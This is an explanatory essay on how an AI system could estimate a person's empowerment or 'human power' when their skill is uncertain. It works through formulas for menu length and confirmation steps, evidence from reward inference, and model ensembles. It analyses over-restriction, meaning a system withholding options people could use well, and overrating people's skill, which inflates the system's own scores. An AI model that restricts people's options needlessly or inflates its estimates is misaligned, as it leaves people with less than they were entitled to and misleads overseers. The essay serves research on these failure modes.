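# Estimating human empowerment when a person's abilities are uncertain: averages, worst cases, confidence weights and updating

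## What is being estimated, and why it needs a model of the person

AI safety researchers have proposed human empowerment as an objective for AI systems. Most assistants are designed to pursue a goal that the user states or the system infers from behaviour. An empowering system instead tries to preserve or widen the range of things a person can bring about, and lets the person choose among them. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give two main reasons for this approach. First, people's goals change and their behaviour often doesn't reveal them, so a system that relies on inferred goals will sometimes pursue the wrong ones. Second, automated decisions may gradually reduce people's control over their own affairs, and an objective built around that control would directly counter this.

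A system meant to empower a person has to estimate how much that person can do, because it cannot look this up. The estimate depends on where actions lead in the world, and on how skilled the person is, how often they slip, and how far ahead they plan. The same control room gives a trained operator a great deal of power and a confused visitor hardly any. A system with the wrong model of the person may give them many options they cannot handle, or withhold options they would have used well. The natural response is to hedge by making decisions that hold up under several models of the person. Hedging may prevent both mistakes, or it may only make the system more cautious without anyone checking whether the caution is justified. Which of these happens depends largely on exactly what the system is estimating.

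### Empowerment as channel capacity

The older measure goes back to Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, who wanted a general-purpose drive for organisms and artificial agents and had no human user in mind. They treated an agent's actions as a signal sent into the world, and the agent's later sensor readings as the signal that arrives. Information theory already had a measure of how much gets through: mutual information, the number of bits that the arriving signal carries, on average, about the one sent. That number depends on how often the sender uses each signal. Klyubin and colleagues therefore took the largest value that any pattern of use can produce, which engineers call the capacity of the channel:

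empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is an action or a sequence of n actions, and S′ is what the agent senses n steps later, though work on human users generally uses the state of the world instead. I is the mutual information between A and S′, and p(a) ranges over all probability distributions over the actions. An empowerment of zero bits means that nothing the agent does makes a perceptible difference.

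Suppose a panel has four buttons, each of which lights its own lamp. Anyone who sees the lamp knows which button was pressed, so the capacity is log2 4 = 2 bits. If two of the buttons are rewired to light the same lamp, only three outcomes are possible, and the capacity drops to log2 3, about 1.58 bits. If every button lights a lamp at random, the capacity is zero. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes a more extreme case, in which 99 of 100 actions have the same effect and one has a different effect. Choosing among all 100 equally often gives a mutual information of about 0.05 nats (a nat is roughly 1.44 bits), as though the agent had almost no choice. The capacity is 0.69 nats, or one bit, which is the correct value for two distinct effects.

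Computing the capacity also gives the distribution of actions that achieves it, which is easy to mistake for a prediction of behaviour. On the rewired panel, this distribution lights each lamp a third of the time, so the two duplicate buttons together are pressed a third of the time. Someone who wanted a particular lamp would not press the buttons this way. Klyubin and colleagues described the distribution as the one an agent should follow to send the most information through the channel, but later authors don't use it to describe or choose behaviour. In Mohamed and Rezende's *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015), the agent uses it only for internal planning and acts on a separate policy. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026),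 use it to score a situation and warn against reading it as a forecast of what the human will do.

The formula therefore depends on how the world responds to actions, and not on the user's aims or competence. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) state in *Empowerment* that it measures an agent's potential to change its future, whether or not the agent ever does so. Leaving out aims and competence amounts to a strong assumption that the user could exploit every distinguishable outcome, though the omission may appeal to a designer who knows little about the user.

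### Human power as the chance of attaining goals

Heitzig and Potham build their alternative from goals. They define a goal as a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which the left lamp is on. The system needs a broad list of goals that a person might have, but it does not estimate which one the person actually has.

It does need a capability model, which Heitzig and Potham call a goal-conditioned human policy. For every situation and every goal on the list, the capability model gives the probability of each action the person might take if they were pursuing that goal. Every assumption about skill, error and foresight sits in this one component. Combining it with a model of the world, the system works out C, the person's chance of attaining a goal g from a state s, with a discount for delay:

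- C(s, g) = 1 if the goal already holds in s;
- C(s, g) = 0 if the process has ended and the goal does not hold;
- in every other case, C(s, g) = γ × the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′.

The average takes account of what the modelled person might do, what other people might do, and what the AI system itself will do. The factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a goal that the person is certain to reach in exactly three steps scores 0.97. Human power then combines the goals into a single number of bits:

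I(s) = log2 Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over all goals g

Ignoring the discount, a person who is certain to reach whichever of k goals they choose has log2 k bits of human power. A flawless user of the four-lamp panel therefore has 2 bits, the same as the panel's capacity.

The reliability exponent ζ matters when success is uncertain. If a person can choose between two certain outcomes, the sum is 2 × 1^ζ = 2, or 1 bit of power. If the choice is instead between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible results, the person can reach four goals, each with probability 1/2, and the sum is 4 × (1/2)^ζ. At ζ = 1 this is also 2, so a choice between gambles counts as much as a choice between certain outcomes. At ζ = 2 it is 1, or 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham require that power increase when some chance of success shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so ζ must be greater than 1.

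Their case for setting ζ to exactly 2 rests on symmetry. If one of k outcomes arrives at random whatever the person does, the person is powerless and chance is all-powerful, so it seems fitting that the score should be as far below zero as an all-powerful person's score is above it. Only ζ = 2 gives that score, −log2 k. This is more an appealing convention than a discovery about power, and a designer could reasonably choose another value.

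To represent skill, Heitzig and Potham suggest a Boltzmann policy, a standard formula in which better actions are more probable but mistakes still happen. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the modelled person favours the better actions; at β = 0 they choose at random. In a one-step choice where the right option is worth 1 and every other option 0, the person picks the right one over any single wrong one at odds of w = e^β to 1. This number w, the skill weight, is often easier to think about than β. With k options the chance of picking correctly is w / (w + k − 1). On the four-lamp panel, again without the discount and with ζ = 2, the arithmetic runs as follows:

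| Skill weight w | β | Chance of pressing the right button | Human power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25% | −2 bits |
| 2 | 0.69 | 40% | −0.64 bits |
| 7 | 1.95 | 70% | 0.97 bits |
| unlimited | unlimited | 100% | 2 bits |

The panel's capacity is 2 bits in every row, and no one can have more power than that. A system that mistook a person with w = 2 for one with w = 7 would overstate their power by 1.6 bits. A high exponent ζ magnifies any mistake about the person's skill, for the same reason that it steers the system away from unreliable options. When all k goals are equally attainable, the formula reduces to log2 k + ζ log2 C, so doubling the assumed chance of success adds ζ bits to the estimate.

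Heitzig and Potham also prove that, in one-step problems where each outcome is a goal, human power is at least as large as empowerment if ζ = 1 and the person always takes the best action for the goal at hand. The inequality can fail once the modelled person makes mistakes. They interpret channel capacity as corresponding to a fully rational actor. This seems right, and it means a system that uses capacity still models the person, but as someone who never makes mistakes.

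### What earlier methods assumed about the person

Researchers who have run methods for estimating empowerment have made various assumptions, often without stating them as a model of the person. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) built what they believed was the first assistant to use the idea behind empowerment successfully with real users. They began with a grid world in which heavy blocks hem in a simulated person and the assistant can move the blocks. The assistant sampled 1,000 trajectories and took the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. It had no information about the person's goal or policy, and the researchers assumed only that the person could step into any free neighbouring square.

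With four blocks around a person in the centre of the grid, this person always reached the goal. When an assistant instead tried to infer the goal from two candidates, both wrong, the person reached it 55% of the time. When the candidates included the true goal, the person always reached it, and took 2.57 steps on average, against 4.8 in the first case.

Stepping into an empty square takes no skill, so the assumption caused no problem there. For their study with real users, who had to land a simulated spacecraft, Du and colleagues needed a faster method, so they measured the variance of the end states that random trajectories reach. Using this proxy raised users' success rate, but it is not a close measure of competence, because a wide scatter of end states under random actions does not necessarily mean that a person can steer to any one of them. Du and colleagues saw part of this problem.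 In one of their illustrations, a robot controls several doors, one of which the person does not fit through. Opening that door adds nothing to the person's empowerment, but someone has to supply the fact that the person does not fit.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) get their information about the person from data. Instead of maximising over action distributions, they compute the mutual information between the human's current action and a later state under the policies that the human and assistant actually follow, and sum it over time with a discount. They call this effective empowerment. The original, maximised quantity is now often called *potential* empowerment, and *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) presents the two definitions together.

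Myers and colleagues estimate effective empowerment with neural networks trained by contrastive learning, which teaches them to distinguish futures that followed a given moment from futures that did not. One network receives the human's action as input and another does not, and the difference between their outputs indicates how much the action shifted the odds of a given future. In a kitchen layout of the cooperative game Overcooked, their assistant scored 91.3, against 69.3 for an assistant that acted at random and 5.1 for the variance proxy. The human in these games was a program that imitated human play, and Myers and colleagues note that they ran no tests with real people.

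Effective empowerment depends on how the person behaves, but the four-lamp panel suggests that it doesn't reflect skill. If the person wants each lamp equally often, a perfect user and a user who presses at random both press the four buttons equally often. Both score 2 bits, as does everyone in the table above. A person who always wants the same lamp and always gets it scores zero, because their presses never vary. Myers and colleagues prove that for a Boltzmann-rational person, with goals spread evenly over all states and a long enough horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of the average reward. This links effective empowerment to success, but leaves room for large differences in skill above the bound.

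*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the same approach to language models. Its assistant completes text for a user and learns to write the predictable parts, on the reasoning that a person gains little influence by typing what anyone could have guessed. Computing that influence exactly requires the user's own policy, which the developers did not have, so they used a pre-trained language model in place of the human. The capability model therefore depends on what that language model can predict. It may suit an experienced programmer better than a beginner, who does not find the same parts routine.

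Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of their 2026 proposal, put the assumptions in the open. They model the person's behaviour as a mixture:

π(s, g) = ν × π⁰(s, g) + (1 − ν) × (a Boltzmann policy with rationality β)

With probability ν, the person acts out of habit, following a default policy π⁰ that also reflects social norms. Otherwise they deliberate imperfectly, and β sets how well. The component μ represents the person's beliefs about how other people will act, which may be wrong. Because β can vary between situations, the system has a reason to lead people into situations where they think more clearly. The paper mentions that a system might estimate β from observation.

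This model deliberately makes the unrealistic assumption that a person plans as though the AI system will take the worst action it has not bindingly ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they included this assumption to make the system want to commit itself, for instance by labelling its buttons properly, and not because people think that way. The incentive is sensible, but it shows that a capability model can be deliberately inaccurate. Anyone who later compares such a model with real behaviour will have to separate intended pessimism from error.

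### High capacity with no attainable goal

Getting the person's skill right does not make an estimate safe if the measure contains no goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved this in November 2026 with a small example. A person stands in a hub with four rooms leading off it, and each of their possible goals is to enter one of the rooms. Next to them is a board with seven switches that affect nothing but their own positions. The interaction lasts three steps. The AI system has two policies: block the rooms and leave the switches working, or open the rooms and freeze the switches.

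With the switches working, the person has eight distinguishable moves at each step (flip one of the seven, or leave them all alone). Over three steps this gives a capacity of 3 × log2 8 = 9 bits. With the rooms open, the person can enter any of the four at the first, second or third step, or never enter one, which makes 13 possible histories and a capacity of log2 13, or about 3.70 bits. A system that maximises empowerment will choose the switchboard, which gives 5.3 bits more. The chance of attaining every goal is 0 with the switchboard and 1 with the rooms open, where human power is the full log2 4 = 2 bits.

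Capacity is higher for the switchboard whenever the switches outnumber the goals, and the margin grows without limit as designers add switches or steps. Real environments are like this, since people care whether a room is clean and not where each speck of dust lies. The modelled person in the example makes no mistakes. They head for the room they want at every step, but the doors do not open. So a person can be left with many useless options even when the model of their skill is correct. Hedging over skill would not have helped, because capacity is the same at every skill level.

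A second result in the same paper is that rearranging an interface so that each command does what a different one used to do can reduce the person's chance of attaining any goal to zero, without changing how much information outcomes carry about the person's goal. On the four-lamp panel, swapping all the labels keeps the capacity at 2 bits, but the user then gets the wrong lamp every time.

Capacity does somewhat better in less contrived settings. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random one-step environments in which every outcome was a possible goal, so pointless switches could not exist, and again assumed a person who always chose the best action. They ranked the 50 states in each environment by capacity and by a quantity that rises strictly with human power. The rank correlation averaged 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings. Capacity is therefore usable as a rough guide in such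 environments, but it is a poor basis for picking the best state.

The paper does not present human power as a safe objective either. It concludes only that any positive guarantee about what people can still do has to come from a measure of attainment. Attainment depends on the capability model, so the guarantee is only as good as that model.

### Two ways to go wrong, and how far anyone hedges

A poor estimate can cause two opposite problems. *Option clutter* means offering so many options, or such unusable ones, that the person attains less than they would with fewer. The switchboard is an example of unusable options, while a system that overrates the person's skill can offer more choices than they can sort through. *Over-restriction* means withholding or slowing options that the person could have used well, and a system that underrates their skill tends to do this. The capability model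 directly affects both problems, because in Heitzig and Potham's formulas, assumptions about skill and slips determine how long a menu the system offers and how often it asks for confirmation before it obeys.

Over-restriction is probably the harder of the two to notice. An observer can see a person struggle with forty buttons, but has no record of what someone would have done with a fifth button they never received.

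As of late 2026, the main proposals mostly do not treat the capability model as uncertain, although much depends on it. No published estimate of human empowerment or human power appears to hedge explicitly over several capability models. Heitzig and Potham take the human policy as given. They discuss hedging in an appendix, but against a breakdown or corruption of the AI system, so that people do not come to depend on it too heavily.

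They also have the system maximise power only softly, choosing better-scoring actions more often without always taking the top one, partly because errors in the model can make an action look more empowering than it is. This gives some protection, but it loosens the system's choices by the same rule whether the model overrates the person, underrates them, or is wrong about something else. They also warn of "wishful thinking", in which training or design choices yield a convenient but inaccurate model of human behaviour. Such a model would probably overrate the person, because modelling someone as more capable produces a higher score.

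Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their theoretical work. Their guarantees hold for the modelled human and apply to the real one only as far as the model is accurate. They leave it to future work to develop a model that improves through interaction and has a bound on its error.

Engineers in neighbouring fields have done more to model this uncertainty, though for other purposes. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) presents a robot controller that keeps an ensemble of candidate models of its human partner, with a probability for each. The candidates differ in how many levels of strategic reasoning they attribute to the person. The controller updates the probabilities during the task, gives less weight to old evidence, and uses the whole distribution to choose its next action. It is designed to perform a control task well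 and does not measure what the person is able to attain.

The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) found that only 10 of the 50 works it covered modelled uncertainty about the human. Most of those 10 relied on coarse traits, self-reports or people's habits of reliance instead of estimating the person's state during the interaction.

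## What a wrong estimate of skill does to the person

A mistaken capability model harms a person only when it changes what the system does. Heitzig and Potham's formulas for menu length and for confirmations are simple enough to show the effects of such a mistake. The same mistake does far more harm in one of these decisions than in the other.

### How many options to offer

Suppose the system can give someone a menu of any length k. Each option reliably achieves a different goal, and the person wants one of them. As on the lamp panel, the person picks correctly with probability w / (w + k − 1). All k goals are equally attainable, and human power comes to

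I(k) = log2 [ k × w^ζ / (w + k − 1)^ζ ]

A longer menu adds goals to the sum but makes each of them harder to reach, because the person has more wrong options to stumble into. To find the length at which these effects balance, set the derivative with respect to k to zero. This gives 1/k = ζ / (w + k − 1), and therefore

k = (w − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With ζ = 2, the best menu simply has w − 1 options. A system that maximised channel capacity would keep adding options forever.

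Because w = e^β, the best menu grows exponentially with β. Adding 0.7 to β roughly doubles the menu, and adding 2.3 makes it about ten times as long. A small error in β can therefore put dozens of extra buttons on the menu.

These menus are longer than many designers would choose. With ζ = 2, a highly skilled person who receives their best menu picks the right option only slightly more than half the time. As skill rises, the success rate at the best menu approaches 1 − 1/ζ, so a designer who wanted people to succeed 90% of the time would need a ζ of about 10. Heitzig and Potham's symmetry argument for ζ = 2 does not establish how much failure people will accept in return for more choice.

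### Three people and three menus

This example uses ζ = 2 and three possible users, with skill weights of 4, 16 and 64. Heitzig and Potham do not give the example, but its figures come from putting these numbers into their formula.

| Skill weight w | Best menu | Power with 3 options | Power with 15 options | Power with 63 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 options | 0.42 bits | −0.43 bits | −2.11 bits |
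| 16 | 15 options | 1.25 bits | 2.09 bits | 1.41 bits |
| 64 | 63 options | 1.50 bits | 3.34 bits | 4.02 bits |

If the system mistakes the least skilled person for the most skilled, it offers 63 options when 3 would have been best, and the person's power falls from 0.42 bits to −2.11. The opposite mistake gives the most skilled person 3 options when 63 would have been best, and their power falls from 4.02 bits to 1.50. The loss is 2.53 bits in both cases.

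Option clutter and over-restriction do equal harm here, but only the clutter would stand out in a usage log. The least skilled person, given 63 options, picks the right one 6% of the time, while the most skilled person, restricted to 3 options, succeeds 97% of the time. A designer who judged menus by success rate would give everyone the 3-option menu and believe it worked well.

The equal losses are no accident. With ζ = 2, the loss depends only on the ratio r between the menu's actual length and its best length:

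loss = log2 [ (1 + r)² / (4r) ]

The loss is the same for r and 1/r, so a menu that is five times too long loses as many bits as one that is five times too short. A menu of twice or half the best length loses only 0.17 bits. The loss is 0.85 bits at a factor of five and 2.53 bits at a factor of 21, and beyond that each doubling adds nearly a whole bit. A rough estimate of someone's skill is therefore good enough for the system, as long as it has the right order of magnitude.

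The symmetry disappears at other values of ζ. With ζ = 3, and ignoring that menu lengths are whole numbers, a menu that is 21 times too long loses 4.4 bits and one that is 21 times too short loses 2.7. With ζ = 1.5, the losses are 1.4 and 2.2 bits, so the short menu is worse. A designer who sets the reliability exponent is therefore also deciding which mistake counts as worse, probably without meaning to. That decision affects any rule for choosing a single menu for all three people, whether the rule averages or guards against the worst case.

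### How often to ask for confirmation

In Heitzig and Potham's other example, someone wants the system to do either A or B and gives the order by pressing a button. Each time, they press the wrong button with probability ε. The system commits in advance to a number of presses, k. If all k presses agree, it carries out the order, and if they disagree, the round starts again. Let p = (1 − ε)^k be the chance that every press is right, and q = 1 − p − ε^k the chance that the presses disagree. The person's chance of getting what they want, discounted for delay, is then

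C = γ^k p / (1 − γ^k q)

Extra presses make it less likely that the system acts on a slip, but they take time. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, each press costs about 1% of the goal's value. The formula gives these results:

| Error rate per press | C with one press | C with two presses | C with three presses | Best number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.969 | one, very narrowly |
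| 10% | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.958 | two |
| 30% | 0.693 | 0.816 | 0.856 | three |

Suppose the system cannot tell whether its user is the careful person in the top row or the error-prone one in the bottom row. Asking the careful person for three presses lowers their attainment from 0.980 to 0.969 and their power by 0.03 bits. Asking the error-prone person for only one press leaves their attainment at 0.693 instead of 0.856 and their power 0.61 bits lower. Here it makes sense to assume the worse user, because the extra presses add only a short delay. On the menu, the same assumption would take options away and lower the most skilled person's power by 2.53 bits.

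The best menu size also depends more strongly on skill than the best number of presses does. With only two buttons to choose from, the three people in the menu example would press the wrong one about 20%, 6% and 1.5% of the time. Their best numbers of presses are three, two and two, although their best menu sizes differ by a factor of 21. If the system confused the least skilled person with the most skilled, neither would lose more than 0.05 bits from being given the wrong number of presses. For very patient people, the best number of presses is roughly ln(1 − γ) / ln ε, which changes slowly with the error rate ε, while the best menu size grows exponentially with β.

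Heitzig and Potham point out that the best number of presses can rise with the error rate and then fall again, because a very error-prone person often fails to confirm a correct order. With γ = 0.99, the best number drops back to two at an error rate of about 46%, and to one at about 49%, where the presses carry almost no information and repeating them mostly wastes time. A system that added a confirmation whenever its estimate of the person's skill fell would therefore delay the most error-prone people with little benefit to them.

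The formula also assumes that each press carries an independent chance of a slip. Someone who has misread the labels will press the wrong button every time, however many confirmations the system requires. Extra presses delay this person without protecting them, and clearer labels would help more. Setting the number of confirmations therefore requires knowing whether the errors are slips or misunderstandings, not just that the estimated error rate is 10%.

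Assumptions unrelated to skill can matter just as much. Heitzig and Potham found that a 10% error rate called for three presses in the 2025 version of their proposal and two in the 2026 version, though the person was the same. In 2025 they discounted only the delay from failed rounds, and in 2026 they also discounted the time taken by the successful round. This change in discounting moves the answer as far as changing the error rate from 10% to 30%. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999, which describes a more patient person, also moves the answer from two presses to three.

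Both versions assume, for simplicity, that the system's objective counts only the person's current power. The 2025 paper notes that if the objective also counted later power, the system would ask for confirmation more often, because the person's choice stays open until the order is carried out. Some of the delay would then come from the objective itself, so a better estimate of the person's error rate would not remove that part.

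### What research on reward inference suggests

The closest evidence on wrong human models comes from reward inference, in which a system infers what people want from what they do. The system needs a model of how people's wants produce their actions, and researchers have studied what happens when that model is wrong. Their findings concern errors about goals, not power, so they don't automatically carry over, but they do show which kinds of error tend to matter.

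Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that when actions vary continuously, a nearly correct model of a person's behaviour can still lead a system to infer a badly wrong reward. They constructed a hypothetical person whose behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions that appear in the data, though they consider such a person unlikely to exist.

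Hong and colleagues also proved that the expected error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the gap between the model and the person. The proof requires a smoothness condition on behaviour, which roughly means that making something more rewarding never makes a person less inclined to choose it. They found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, but their simulations were mostly consistent with the result. The simulated people overestimated their control over events, undervalued later rewards, or were still learning the task.

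Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player guides a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then changed the assumed model step by step from a near-perfect player into this imitation. As the model changed, the system's estimate of where the players wanted to land improved, with no sign that a small error in the model caused a huge error in the estimate. This is encouraging, although the test covered only ten people and one game.

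Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, objected that Hong and colleagues measured error as the distance between the parameters of two rewards, which can be tiny even when the rewards rank all courses of action in opposite orders. They also noted that nobody had established whether the smoothness condition usually holds. They instead used a distance that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0 only when two rewards rank all courses of action alike. By this measure, no continuous model of behaviour, including the standard Boltzmann model, guarantees a small error in the reward, even if the person departs from the model only very slightly.

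The findings on individual parameters are more useful for estimating power. If the system is slightly wrong about the discount rate or about how actions lead to outcomes, the inferred reward can be off by about 0.5, which means it is almost unrelated to the true one. An error in β of any size is harmless, because β only multiplies the value of each action in the Boltzmann model. A system that assumes twice the true β infers a reward half as large and ranks everything in the same order.

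An error in β does not change the inferred ranking of goals, but it changes the best menu exponentially. A developer might reasonably conclude from reward inference that β needs little attention, and then use the same default value in a system that decides how many options people get.

Even within reward inference, a wrong β is no longer harmless when data are scarce. Skalse and Abate assume that the system observes the person's complete pattern of behaviour. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, gave their system only five pieces of feedback at a time, and found that overestimating β did much more damage than underestimating it. When the assumed β is too high, the system treats a mistake as strong evidence of what the person wants, because the probability that the model gives to that mistake under the person's true reward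 falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. A low assumed β keeps the system uncertain, and if the person makes no mistakes, the true reward still fits the data as well as any other.

Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who cannot estimate β accurately to guess low. This advice does not transfer to menus, because a low β in the menu formula removes options from the person, whereas in reward inference it makes the system's conclusions less certain. With ζ = 2, guessing too low does exactly as much harm as guessing too high by the same factor. The advice holds up better for confirmations, since an unnecessary press is a small inconvenience, but it fails for someone whose presses are close to random.

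The same paper gives a reason to doubt that a person has a single β. In a study with seven users, Ghosal and colleagues asked people to demonstrate a route through a grid with deliberately slippery controls, and also to say which of two routes was better. People compared routes almost perfectly but had more trouble with the demonstrations. Fitting β to each person's data improved what the system learned from the demonstrations but made little difference to what it learned from the comparisons. Seven users are too few to settle much, but the result fits common sense, since someone may know exactly what they want and still be unable to work the controls. A skill weight estimated from one interface may be badly wrong for another.

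Some human limitations do not fit any value of β. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who overestimated the likelihood of good outcomes, and fitting β to them did not improve on the default value. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan compared a system that knew a simulated person's kind of irrationality with one that always assumed a Boltzmann-rational person. Using the wrong model impaired reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a poor reward nearby because they cannot see a better one further away. The system assumes they can see both and concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one. In a power estimate, the same mistake would make the system count the distant goal as one the person could easily reach.

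A system can also be wrong about which options the person was able to consider. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), Freedman, Shah and Dragan describe a shopper who is effectively unable to judge a cheaper package and buys the one with flashy packaging. A robot that doesn't account for this concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes the person's choice for the worst one available and moves towards the opposite of what they want. Freedman and colleagues found that some of these errors are much less harmful than others, and suggest that designers could deliberately lean towards the milder ones. This kind of error is especially serious for power estimates, because an option that the person cannot evaluate raises the number of options counted but not what they can achieve.

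More recent work has tried to describe the limitation itself. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models a user with imperfect memory who acts sensibly on what they remember, and whose behaviour looks irrational only to an observer who remembers more. The assistant tries to infer the user's memory capacity and track their current beliefs. Someone who presses the wrong button because they have forgotten an earlier step may need a reminder, but an empowering system that recorded only a low β would shorten their menu instead. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines how much error must be removed from a behavioural model before its conclusions are accurate, but no comparable analysis exists for human power.

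### Whether long menus really hurt people

The menu formula implies that too many options leave a person worse off. Psychologists have tested a related idea, choice overload, which holds that a larger selection can make people less motivated to choose or less satisfied with what they chose. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 63 conditions from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect was almost exactly zero, and it stayed close to zero when they left out their own experiments.

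The individual results varied widely, however, with some experiments finding strong overload and others finding that people did better with more options. Scheibehenne and colleagues identified several conditions that might be important, but none that reliably produced overload. They had earlier tried to produce it by varying such things as the attractiveness of the options and the perceived variety. According to the British Psychological Society, most of those experiments showed no overload, and only having to justify one's choice increased it.

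*Choice overload*, a later review and meta-analysis (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015), described the evidence that more options can be detrimental as voluminous, but still treated whether and when this happens as an open question. Together, these reviews don't support a general rule that long menus are bad for people, though they don't rule out that long menus are bad for some people in some situations.

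This evidence bears only indirectly on the formula, which concerns a person who wants one particular outcome and may fail to get it. The experiments mostly didn't measure that kind of failure. Someone choosing among jams usually has no single right answer and may be happy with whatever they pick. A long menu could lower a person's success rate without changing their satisfaction, particularly if they never found out that a better option was there.

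The three-person example also shows how an average effect near zero could hide large effects on individuals. If the menu grows from 3 options to 63, the least skilled person loses 2.53 bits, the middle one gains 0.16, and the most skilled gains 2.53, for an average change of 0.05 bits. The example is not evidence that the formula is right, because many other explanations could account for the mixed results in the experiments. But it does show that an average effect of zero doesn't justify offering everyone the same long menu.

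A more serious doubt is that, in the Boltzmann model, every wrong option distracts the person equally, however long they have used the system and however well the designer has organised the menu. People can ignore most of a menu. If the least skilled person in the example kept to three familiar options out of 63, they would still have their 0.42 bits despite the overlong menu. But someone whose menu is too short cannot choose the missing options. Where people can filter their options in this way, the formula therefore overstates the harm of extra options and makes over-restriction look comparatively harmless.

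The formula can make the opposite error, offering too many options, when some wrong choices are dangerous. It treats every wrong pick as a missed goal, so choosing the wrong song counts the same as deleting the wrong file. A few dangerous options could justify a much shorter menu than the person's skill alone would suggest, or a confirmation step for those options.

Designers could check the assumption about distraction by measuring one person's success on menus of different lengths. Someone with a skill weight of w = 16 should pick correctly 89% of the time from 3 options, 53% from 15, and 21% from 63. If their success falls more slowly than this, they are probably filtering the menu, and a system that estimated their skill weight from short menus will offer them too few options.

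## Averaging over several models of the person

A designer who has watched someone use menus of several lengths can fit a model to that person. Usually, though, the system must choose a menu before it has such data, when the person's skill weight might be 4, 16 or 64. One option is to average over an ensemble, a set of capability models with a weight on each. The outcome depends on which models the designer includes and what the system averages.

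### Which models to include

The most useful parameters to vary are those that change the system's decisions in different ways. The rationality parameter β determines the best menu length and may need a separate value for each interface. Motor noise, meaning physical slips when pressing buttons, matters mostly for confirmations. Planning depth determines which goals to count, because someone who looks two steps ahead has little chance of reaching a goal that takes four deliberate steps, whatever their β.

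Heitzig and Potham's model of the person mixes habits with deliberation. If a fifth of someone's presses go to a habitual button, their chance of reaching nearly every other goal falls by 20%. With ζ = 2, this lowers the power estimate by about 0.64 bits at every menu length, so it hardly affects which menu is best. A designer can probably leave habits out when choosing a menu, but not when reporting how much power the person has.

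Designers must also choose a range for each parameter, and they can easily end up guessing. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, took their ranges from research on human reactions and perception. They built 45 simulated partners for a version of Lunar Lander in which the partner controls the side thrusters and an AI agent controls the main engine. Each partner has its own average delays: 80–110 milliseconds to process what it sees, 60–80 to move, and 120–150 to recover before acting again. Individual delays vary around these averages, with a long tail to represent lapses of attention. Partners also miss changes below a threshold, which is between 7% and 11% for speed and between 4.5% and 8% for tilt. A single random number sets both thresholds, so partners that detect smaller changes in speed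 also detect smaller changes in tilt.

Linking abilities like this is good practice for any ensemble. With five parameters and three values for each, varying them independently produces 243 models, many of which describe people who are unlikely to exist. But the ranges Simmons and colleagues chose cover slow movement and imperfect vision but not misunderstandings. Each partner also trains until it plays about as well as its limits allow, which a real beginner has not done. Simmons and colleagues report preliminary evidence that these partners play more like people than unconstrained agents do, but had not yet run their planned study with human players.

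Designers often give every model the same weight, but this isn't neutral because the average still depends on how the models are spaced. Suppose the skill weight w lies somewhere between 4 and 64. Half of the models fall below w = 16 if the designer spaces them evenly over β, while the halfway point rises to w = 34 if the spacing is even over w. The second ensemble therefore describes a much more capable person, even though both cover the same range.

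Near-duplicates also distort the weights, because including two almost identical models counts one kind of person twice. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, checked for near-duplicates in populations of eight simulated partners for Overcooked, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when partners choose actions identically. In one kitchen, a population trained for variety scored 0.200 overall, but its closest pair scored only 0.005, so two of the eight partners were nearly identical despite the higher overall score.

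### When agreement between models means little

Averaging several models reduces error only as far as their errors are independent. If the error of each model has variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation r, the average of n models has an error variance of

σ² × [r + (1 − r) / n]

If the models' errors have a correlation of r = 0.8, averaging three models removes 13% of the error variance, and no number of models can remove more than 20%, because averaging does not reduce the error they share. Disagreement between the models reflects only the independent part of their error, so they look most trustworthy when most of their error is shared.

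Networks that learn from the same data are especially prone to this. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) needed a model of people building houses in Minecraft for *AssistanceZero*. They recorded 18 sessions with five people, half solo and half with a human helper. They then trained three networks to imitate the builders, one on the solo sessions, one on the helped sessions and one on all of them. People working alone completed 80% of a house in ten minutes, while the three networks completed 30%, 40% and 41%.

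These networks' estimates differed by at most 11 percentage points, but the best of them was 39 points too low. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that small mistakes accumulated as the networks played. A system that used this spread as its margin of error would be confident in an estimate of about half the true rate, and would probably restrict people unnecessarily.

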